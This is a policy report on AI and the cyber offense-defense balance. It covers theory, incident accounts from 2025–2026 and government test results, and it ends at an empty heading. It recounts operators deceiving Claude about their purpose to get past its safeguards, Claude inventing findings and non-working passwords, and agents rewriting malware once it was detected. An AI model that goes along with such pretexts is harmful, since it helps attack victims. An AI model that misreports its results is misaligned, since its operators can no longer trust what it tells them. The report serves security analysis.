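# Will AI enable a major cyberattack, and does it favor attackers or defenders?

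## How cyberattacks work and what the offense-defense balance means

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or damage someone else's computer systems. Criminals do it for money, mostly through theft, fraud and extortion. States do it to spy and occasionally to sabotage. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) cites estimates of trillions of dollars in losses and damage a year, on top of hundreds of billions spent on defense. It also cites attacks that brought down Ukraine's energy grid, the Colonial Pipeline and hospitals across the United States.

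AI can now do a good part of the technical work of both attack and defense. An AI model can read code, find a vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do) and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. An AI agent, which uses tools and takes many steps without a person directing each one, can then probe a network. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

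Whether AI will enable a major cyberattack and whether it favors attackers or defenders are separate questions that can have different answers. A major cyberattack is one that seriously disrupts essential services or causes losses on a national scale. The offense-defense balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders, given what each spends. Suppose AI halves the chance that any single attempt succeeds, but cheap AI labor lets attackers try ten times as often. Defenders would stop a larger share of attempts, yet successful attacks would still rise fivefold. Or suppose nearly every organization becomes safer except a few water utilities with twenty-year-old equipment. Average losses would fall, but a major attack on those utilities could still happen. Conversely, attackers could gain for years by extorting small firms without any one attack reaching national scale.

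### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a hospital. It starts with reconnaissance, finding out which of the hospital's machines face the internet, what software they run, and who works in the billing office. To gain entry, the group may then exploit a vulnerable server, but a stolen password or a deceptive email often works just as well.

The first machine the intruders break into rarely holds what they want. From there they look for saved passwords, gain administrator rights, move towards the patient records and leave themselves a way back in. Then they copy the records, encrypt the originals and demand payment, a crime known as ransomware. A spy would follow much the same path but copy files quietly, while a saboteur would head for the computers that control physical equipment.

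Each stage gives the hospital another chance to notice or block the intruders. Lohn observes that defenders can slow suspicious connections or require a person's approval before anyone deletes or encrypts critical files. If five independent layers of defense each stop nine in ten attempts, one attempt in 100,000 gets through, and adding a sixth would offset a tenfold rise in attempts. Real layers are rarely that independent, because one administrator's password may get an attacker through several of them.

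### The life of a vulnerability

Most vulnerabilities begin as ordinary programming mistakes, which can remain in a product for years. An attacker who finds one first can keep it secret and use it as a zero-day, a vulnerability that the product's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. Even the most careful customers are exposed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) recount in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility used four zero-days in Windows.

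If the software's maker or a friendly researcher finds a vulnerability first, the maker writes, tests and publishes a patch. Customers then race to install it before attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the mistake and exploit it. The vulnerability is now known, and is useful only against systems whose owners have not updated. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

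Installing a patch can take a long time. Many patches need a restart, which a hospital or a factory cannot always stop work for, and a faulty patch can itself cause an outage. Old equipment is the furthest behind on patches. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a lecture by the agency's chief executive.

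### Organizations, costs and goals

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that an offense-defense balance exists only for a particular operation between particular adversaries. Slayton defines the balance as the benefit of offense less its cost, compared with the benefit of defense less its cost. Many policymakers assume that attackers have the advantage, because large programs contain many vulnerabilities and defenders must close all of them while an attacker needs only one. Slayton agrees that complexity helps attackers in this way, but argues that the costs of offense and defense also depend heavily on how well people run their organizations. A software company, for example, can check for common errors before it releases a product. Defenders also have complete access to their own systems, while attackers have only a few ways in. Slayton attributes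 most failures of defense so far to poor management.

Slayton uses Stuxnet as a test case. To sabotage Iran's centrifuges covertly, the United States and Israel had to know how Iranian engineers ran them, down to the methods for controlling pressure. Little of that knowledge is stored on computers, so getting it took expensive and risky human espionage. By Slayton's estimate, the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk of attacks on power stations, but both sides valued the outcome at much more than they spent, and Slayton warns that a determined adversary may accept the expense.

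Skilled labor made up most of the costs on both sides of Stuxnet, and AI makes such labor cheaper. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that a shortage of experts has long limited attackers to a few valuable targets or to generic automated attacks. AI could change that. In a hypothetical case where a tailored attempt costs $10,000 in expert time and a success earns $50,000, the attacker breaks even if one attempt in five succeeds. If AI agents cut the cost to $10, one in 5,000 is enough. Defenders pay experts too, so cheaper labor does not by itself favor either side.

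### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe examine how the offense-defense balance changes when attackers and defenders both scale up. They compare defense to building a border wall. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so finishing the wall far more than doubles its value. More investment on both sides can therefore help attackers at first, while gaps remain, and then help defenders once they have covered nearly everything.

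For zero-days, they express the idea in a formula. Let N be the number of vulnerabilities in the defenders' systems, and let A and D be the attackers' and defenders' efforts, measured in expected discoveries. The expected number of zero-days that attackers acquire is:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of vulnerabilities attackers find, and the rest is the chance that defenders missed any given one. If N is 100 and each side independently finds a share p of the vulnerabilities, attackers find 100p(1 − p) that defenders miss. This number is highest when each side finds half.

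That result assumes that defenders fix everything they find. If they fix only a share f, attackers keep 100p(1 − fp). The table's numbers illustrate this and are not real-world estimates.

| Share of flaws each side finds (p) | Left to attackers if defenders fix all they find | If they fix nine in ten | If they fix half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |

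In the top row, how many of their discoveries defenders fix makes little difference, because each side finds 10 flaws and only one overlaps. In the bottom row, it makes a large difference. If defenders fix everything they find, better discovery tools eventually bring attackers back down to 9 flaws, but if they fix only half, attackers gain from every improvement in discovery. Better discovery starts to reduce the attackers' total once p passes 1/(2f), a point defenders never reach if they fix half or less of what they find.

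The illustration is too favorable to defenders in one respect, because it assumes that attackers must find each flaw themselves. If published patches reveal where the flaws are, attackers also learn of the unfixed flaws they had missed, and the last figure in the table rises from 49.5 to 54. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the theory to "trailing-edge" organizations, which are slow to update and so are the most likely to have a low fixing rate.

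Garfinkel and Dafoe make other simplifying assumptions, and relaxing them can favor either side. The two sides' discoveries might overlap more than they would by chance, for instance if everyone runs similar AI tools, and that favors defenders. If both sides find exactly the same flaws and defenders fix them all, attackers have none left. But if defenders fix only half of them, attackers still have 45 flaws at p = 0.9. The formula also leaves out new vulnerabilities. Garfinkel and Dafoe see a decisive long-run advantage for defenders only if vulnerabilities are discovered faster than programmers introduce new ones, and AI is increasing the amount of code.

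### What AI changes

The broadest attempt to apply such arguments to AI is *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 about the character of cyber conflict, then examined how AI might change each. The analysis produced 44 expected effects but no overall advantage for either side.

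Lohn considers the question of whether AI favors attackers or defenders too broad to answer. If AI made all cyber activity cheaper, defenders might gain most, since they spend more today. But attackers might use their savings to attack more often, and those extra attacks might steal more data while causing fewer or shorter failures of critical systems. Which side gained more would then depend on which harm one counts.

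Lohn's shorter brief is more definite about when defenders would gain. AI should make systems more secure overall as long as it does not uncover vulnerabilities faster than AI-assisted defenders can handle them. Defenders can also run powerful agents on large servers, while an intruder may have to use small models or little data to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders' main handicap is that they need AI to be reliable, since one bad change among thousands of rewritten settings can hurt them more than a failed attempt hurts an attacker. Lohn therefore wants developers to reward dull, dependable work such as writing patches, and governments to fund live patching, which updates systems without stopping them, and software with mathematical proofs of security.

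Lohn is more pessimistic about strategy. Faster preparation lets aggressors time attacks to coincide with a crisis, and an attacker who will settle for any disruption can attempt many attacks. Both points matter more for the likelihood of a major attack than for the average balance between offense and defense.

### How opinion moved

Governments listed cybersecurity among the risks of frontier AI in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. There was little evidence at the time that attackers were using AI. In January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an assessment of the next two years. In February Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models. The hackers had mostly sought help with research, translation and routine coding, and the companies reported no new kind of attack. Later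 that year the NCSC said in its annual review (2024) that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks.

By 2025, the debate was about whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) includes a survey in which experts expected the balance to favor attackers by 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten. These figures are opinions, but the decline over time matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction. The same paper found no measurable effect of AI on remediation and deployment, the fixing half of the model. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that AI had traditionally helped defenders but that newer models might tip the balance toward attackers. In May 2025, the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced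 attacks unlikely before 2027.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition, published in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI, but could not tell whether it had increased the overall scale or severity of attacks, because better detection could also explain the rise in recorded attacks. AI did best at finding vulnerabilities and writing code. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, one system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted in real software. AI did worst at long sequences of steps, where agents lost track of their progress or failed to recover from simple errors. Although one developer had reported an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work, Bengio and colleagues knew of no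 real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. They did not conclude whether AI favors attackers or defenders, and thought the balance would depend partly on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards.

Their finding about long sequences quickly became outdated. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said that two OpenAI models had completed its simulation of the network of a company producing sensitive commercial research. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) ranks this test as the institute's toughest. Unlike a real victim, a simulated network has no staff watching the alarms. Even so, the NCSC published a December blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), whereas its 2026 annual review had still described AI as raising attackers' speed,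 scale and efficiency.

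## Has AI enabled a major cyberattack, and how likely is one?

Attackers have used AI to break into companies, government agencies and infrastructure operators, but none of the best-documented cases up to early December 2026 was a major cyberattack. AI's role grew quickly, though. In late 2025, security researchers were still arguing about whether AI had run most of an intrusion. A year later, agencies in Britain, Italy and Switzerland were reporting attacks by AI agents.

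### The espionage campaign of 2025

The argument began with Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which claimed that AI did 80–90% of the work in one intrusion campaign. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it banned the accounts, notified affected organizations and contacted the authorities.

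People chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work to get past its safeguards. Claude then mapped networks, found and exploited vulnerabilities, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests.

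Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and it presented some public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group also relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools and wrote code mainly to connect them to Claude, which makes the campaign less technically impressive but easier for others to copy.

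### What critics doubted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations check for the same attackers. Beaumont added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The Stack quotes another specialist, known as djnn, who found little in Anthropic's report that outsiders could verify. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators for a group believed to be linked to China, which Volexity thought was using language models.

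Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. Those partners could use the indicators to search their own networks for the attackers, but most potential victims could not.

Critics also doubted the 80–90% figure. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else does. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done.

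Klein agreed that the operation was not fully autonomous. People had to build the framework that connected Claude to its tools, which Klein called the hardest part, and a person reviewed Claude's results between steps. The 80–90% figure covers only the intrusions, not this preparation. Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Even if both numbers are too high, saving anywhere near that much labor would make many more targets worth attacking.

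The attribution also puzzled some observers. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted publicity. As evidence for the attribution, Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and the hackers' schedule of working nine to six with weekends off. This evidence is circumstantial, and he would not disclose the rest.

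Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta also had a stake, since it released models for anyone to download. Security vendors have a reason to make AI attacks sound advanced, because they sell protection against them. When Google reported on autonomous attacks in November 2026, it also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its own AI security product. Such incentives make confirmation from government agencies and competitors more valuable, but they do not make a report false, and Anthropic was also admitting that spies had misused its product.

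### Attacks in 2026

In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit an attacker had that Google believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that.

Anthropic published a much broader account in September. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the operating model of the 2025 campaign. The cases included:

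- A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it.
- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. At an airline, affiliates reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.
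- A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, targeted about 50 organizations. Its agents searched for new vulnerabilities around the clock.
- One French-speaking hacktivist stole about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform.

These were Anthropic's most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse, but they show that small groups can now run campaigns against many victims. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for some of the groups, which answers Beaumont's main complaint. Microsoft had also described one of the Russian group's methods in July. The later cases make the 2025 campaign more plausible, but they do not verify the 80–90% figure, which still rests on Anthropic's own records. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, so these attackers used weaker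 ones.

In a September report on the second quarter, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE. By November it had seen one that inferred vulnerabilities from newly published patches, wrote exploits and used them (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google believes no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or a state, but it identified the attackers as Russian-speaking from comments in their code.

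In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that they knew of no attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. If Google is right, the first one came within nine months of that report. People still had to build the system and start it, and the attack left plenty of traces for investigators, so it is unclear whether this was the kind of "advanced" automated attack that the NCSC had thought unlikely before 2027.

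Other attackers use agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets AI agents probe and break into systems. Developers often build them for authorized security testing, and many are free to download. One, ARTEX, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX.

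In late November, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three of the five targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded, but the agency reported no major disruption. It named neither the victims nor the attackers (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). In the same week, Italy's incident response team said that AI agents had broken into a large number of systems within a few hours.

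In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The hack was not part of a criminal or state campaign, and Otto reports that it did not appear to be aimed at specific targets.

### What incident counts can show

On November 3, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were already finding far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

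Both statements can be true because attackers who adopt AI may attack no more often than before, and AI agents can get in through leaked passwords or badly configured systems without exploiting any software vulnerability. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent attacks were new, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all of them. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people but easy to detect, though the agency warned that stealthier frameworks might follow. Some of the attacks caused downtime on internet-facing services, while others gave intruders access they could use for further activity.

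The NCSC counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to ADS's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* (2025). The count fell to 80 in the year to August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review*. This may mean that AI did little to increase serious attacks that year. But the count also depends on what victims report and how officials rate it, and it ends just before the rise that the agency describes.

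Counting AI-assisted attacks is even harder. Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, and they may notice more cases once an agency tells them what to look for. Organizations came forward voluntarily for the Swiss figures, and many failed attempts probably go unnoticed, so the figures do not imply that AI attacks succeed 80% of the time. The label "AI-assisted" may also stop distinguishing some attacks from others. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks it is safe to assume that all attackers now use AI in some capacity, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

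### How close the cases come to a major attack

Constantin mentions no role for AI in two of the most damaging recent attacks in the NCSC's review. Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from an attack in 2025, which arguably caused losses on a national scale, as the NCSC said that it contributed to weak growth across the UK economy that quarter. The UK and the EU blamed Russia's FSB for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, an attempt at serious disruption that could have cut power to 500,000 people had it worked.

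The AI-assisted cases were smaller or of a different kind. Most involved theft, which can be very damaging without stopping any essential service. The Swiss cases came closest to the definition, because the intruders got into the computers of infrastructure operators. But to control the equipment, a saboteur may still have to reach the control systems and learn how the plant works, as the planners of Stuxnet did.

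Theft from a shared supplier could reach national scale more easily. The ShinyHunters affiliates took data belonging to about 200 organizations through one software provider. If criminals encrypted the systems of a similar provider that hospitals or banks depend on, they could disrupt many organizations at once without understanding any of them in detail. None of Anthropic's cases included such an attack.

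### Deepfake fraud

AI also helps criminals who never break into a computer. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. All of them were deepfakes (AI-generated imitations). The employee made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million ($25 million). Arup later said the fraud had not compromised its systems.

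In its annual report for 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted more than 22,000 complaints with some link to AI. Losses in those complaints came to about $893 million, or around 4% of the nearly $21 billion in total reported losses. The AI figure covers more than deepfakes. It probably misses many cases because it depends on victims recognizing AI, and some of the fraud it includes might have worked without AI.

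These losses are large in total, but they average roughly $40,000 per complaint across thousands of separate frauds. They are a serious crime problem but not a major cyberattack. They are also weak evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders of computer systems, because patching software would not have protected Arup, while a phone call to the real chief financial officer might have.

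### Forecasts to 2028

The NCSC rates the three forecasts below about AI and cyberattacks as "highly likely", which means a probability of roughly 80–90% on the scale British intelligence analysts use. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) distinguishes the first two, and Constantin reports the third.

| Forecast | Published | Deadline | What would fulfill it |
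|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI against known vulnerabilities in old infrastructure technology | July 2026 | By 2028 | Attacks of this kind, with no stated minimum of damage |
| A ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure uses AI-powered malware | November 2026 | Before 2028 | One attack, with no stated minimum of disruption |
| China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations to achieve geopolitical goals | November 2026 | By 2028 | Routine use, which could consist entirely of spying |

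None of these is a forecast of a major attack. A single contained incident would fulfill even the second, which sounds the most alarming. According to RUSI, the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, and it believes about 75% had links to states. With that many incidents a year, it would be surprising if no ransomware gang used AI-written code in any of them. The forecasts also do not isolate AI's part, so they could all come true through attacks that would have succeeded without AI.

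Few incidents are close to major. According to ADS, the NCSC handled 429 in the year to August 2025, of which 18, or about 4%, had the potential for serious impact on essential services. If AI doubled the number of incidents and the mix stayed the same, there would be 36 such cases a year. If most of the extra attacks hit small, badly defended organizations, dangerous incidents would increase much less. The recent attacks fit the second pattern better because they exploit basic mistakes, although infrastructure operators make such mistakes too, as they did in the Swiss cases.

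The answer also depends on what "enable" means. If Hultquist is right that all attackers use AI, a major AI-assisted attack is nearly as likely as a major attack of any kind. It is much harder to estimate the chance of a major attack that would have been too difficult or too expensive without AI, and the NCSC's forecasts give no probability for one.

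## The case that AI favors attackers

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made the best-known official argument that AI favors attackers. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Chismon starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical, while defensive problems are political. An attacker can easily tell whether an exploit works or whether planted malware connects back, so an AI agent can keep trying until it succeeds. Defenders rarely get such a clear signal. A quiet week may mean that their defenses worked, that nobody attacked, or that nobody noticed the intruder.

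Like Lohn, Chismon thinks that mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers, because defenders work on the live systems they are protecting. Martin (2026) reports Chismon's examples in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*: a patch that takes down a company's remote access and a firewall rule that breaks part of its business. Either could cause the outage that the defender wanted to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down however fast their software is.

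Much of the delay comes before the technical work starts, while someone approves the budget for replacing an old server or agrees to a time when the company can stop work for an update. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, points out that no AI product can give these approvals, but a company director could settle many of them in an afternoon. Defenders are therefore at a disadvantage, but not a permanent one. Slayton similarly attributed most failures of defense to poor management.

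Chismon's argument applies best to organizations that run other people's software. A software maker looking for flaws in its own code can tell as clearly as an attacker whether an exploit works, by trying it on a test copy. It can also test a patch before releasing it. Failure also sets some attackers back more than others. A ransomware gang can move on to the next company, but a spy who sets off an alarm may lose months of work and a valuable zero-day.

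Chismon wants defenders to use AI, starting with low-risk tasks such as summarizing threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC suggests judging each task by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The agency is also building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy.

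### Cheap attempts and neglected targets

The falling cost of an attempt matters most for small targets. If each attempt takes $10,000 of expert time, a small dental practice could never pay a large enough ransom to be worth attacking. At $100 per attempt it could, even if its defenses have not weakened. Attackers' limited time used to protect the practice, and it may have no security staff to protect it now.

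In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected some systems to keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion to become more vulnerable. By November 2026, the agency was reporting that attackers' costs had fallen. According to Martin, it attributed this largely to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

After breaking in, however, an extortionist must negotiate with victims, collect the money and hide it from the police. If those steps remain expensive, they limit how many small targets are worth attacking, even when breaking in costs almost nothing.

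### Warnings from officials and experts

In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They wrote that AI would improve defense "over time" but was already increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. They expected frontier models to transform both sides' abilities within months. The warning suggests that attackers will gain sooner, but it does not say which side will gain more in the end.

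Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, has become more worried that AI could favor attackers. His 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, suggested that AI could overturn attackers' traditional advantage, because defense depended more on slow human work. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) warned that AI agents might tip the balance completely towards attackers, and argued that defenders could no longer count on having time to patch a vulnerability after it became known. They also described ways AI could strengthen defense later, so the two essays differ more about the order of events than about the final result.

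### What AI agents can do in tests

An early experiment started a long argument about whether AI agents could hack. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent tools and tested it on 15 publicly known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when it was given the public description of each flaw, but only one without the descriptions. The other models they tested and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none.

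Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, objected that exploits for many of these flaws were already online and that the agent could search the web. Fang and colleagues had also withheld their prompts, so outsiders could not tell whether the agent had worked out an attack or looked one up. The agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. It probably had not memorized those attacks, but it could have found them online.

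More capable models have since made that dispute outdated. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software first. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* cites Anthropic's statement that the model can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits.

If AI gets better at exploiting software flaws but not at finding them, it probably helps attackers more than defenders wherever owners are slow to patch. Attackers can choose from thousands of published flaws that many owners have not patched, so exploiting a flaw is often harder for them than finding one. Defenders also use exploits, to prove which flaws are serious, but they still need to find the flaws that nobody has published.

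Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then spent five months on a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with help from the NCSC and the security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. AISI did not plant a route through the network for attackers to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the simulation in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

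The models started with access to the network but no passwords. They had to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

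If a successful attack earns $50,000, an attacker who spends $168 on each attempt breaks even when about one in 300 succeeds. Criminals cannot simply buy the models at that price, though, because AISI tested versions with their cyber safeguards switched off. The simulated network was also easier to attack than real ones in some respects and harder in others.

| Condition in Zero Energy | Likely effect on the attack |
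|---|---|
| No security team or AI responder was watching | Easier than on a well-monitored network |
| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects passwords in memory, was off | Easier than on a network that uses it |
| A router error let the models reach protected services from the start | Easier than AISI intended |
| There were no employees to deceive and no neglected old machines | Harder than on many real networks |
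| No human expert guided the models | Harder than for a skilled attacker using AI |

The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. AISI therefore draws no conclusion about whether the models could avoid detection or cause harm in a live network. But it considers the results a lower bound, since better supporting software, larger budgets or human help could improve them.

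The NCSC responded in December with its warning of a step change. It thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet its basic security standards. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC also cautions that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. The NCSC now regards risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed even AISI's easier simulation.

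### More exploited vulnerabilities

If attackers are gaining, they should be exploiting more vulnerabilities in the real world. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) examines records from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers used an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025.

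If the rate of 11 zero-days a month lasted, 2026 would end with about 132. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. A single high month would be much weaker evidence than the eight-month average, because attackers sometimes combine three or more zero-days in one operation, and uncovering a few such operations can double a month's count.

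Better detection could also explain part of the rise, since Google can count only the zero-days that someone has detected and disclosed. If investigators are using AI to search for intruders, they may be finding attacks they would once have missed. But Charrier and colleagues think their count of zero-days in routers and security appliances is too low, because most of these devices cannot run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. They also think attackers have become better at hiding. It is unclear from the totals which effect is larger.

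The evidence for a rise in attacks on already-public vulnerabilities is stronger. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. If both totals include the zero-days, attackers went from exploiting about three already-public flaws a month to between six and seven. The rise was steeper for flaws that Google rates as high risk, from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Analysts give that rating to flaws that attackers can exploit reliably and usually on a wide scale (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*).

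Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements and quickly turn them into exploits, but they have not shown that AI caused the increase. Attackers also had more vulnerabilities to choose from, since monthly disclosures roughly doubled between January and August, to 10,740. They exploited only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

Defenders' discoveries can help attackers. For example, an AI research agent made by Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more followed within a week. Customers who took longer than a week to patch were exposed to at least six groups, though keeping the flaw secret until an attacker found it would not have made anyone safer.

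AI-written zero-day exploits have been less successful so far. The first that Google identified, in May 2026, bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The criminals behind it made errors that probably interfered with its use, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google recognized AI's part from clues such as an invented severity score in the code.

### The dispute over open-weight models

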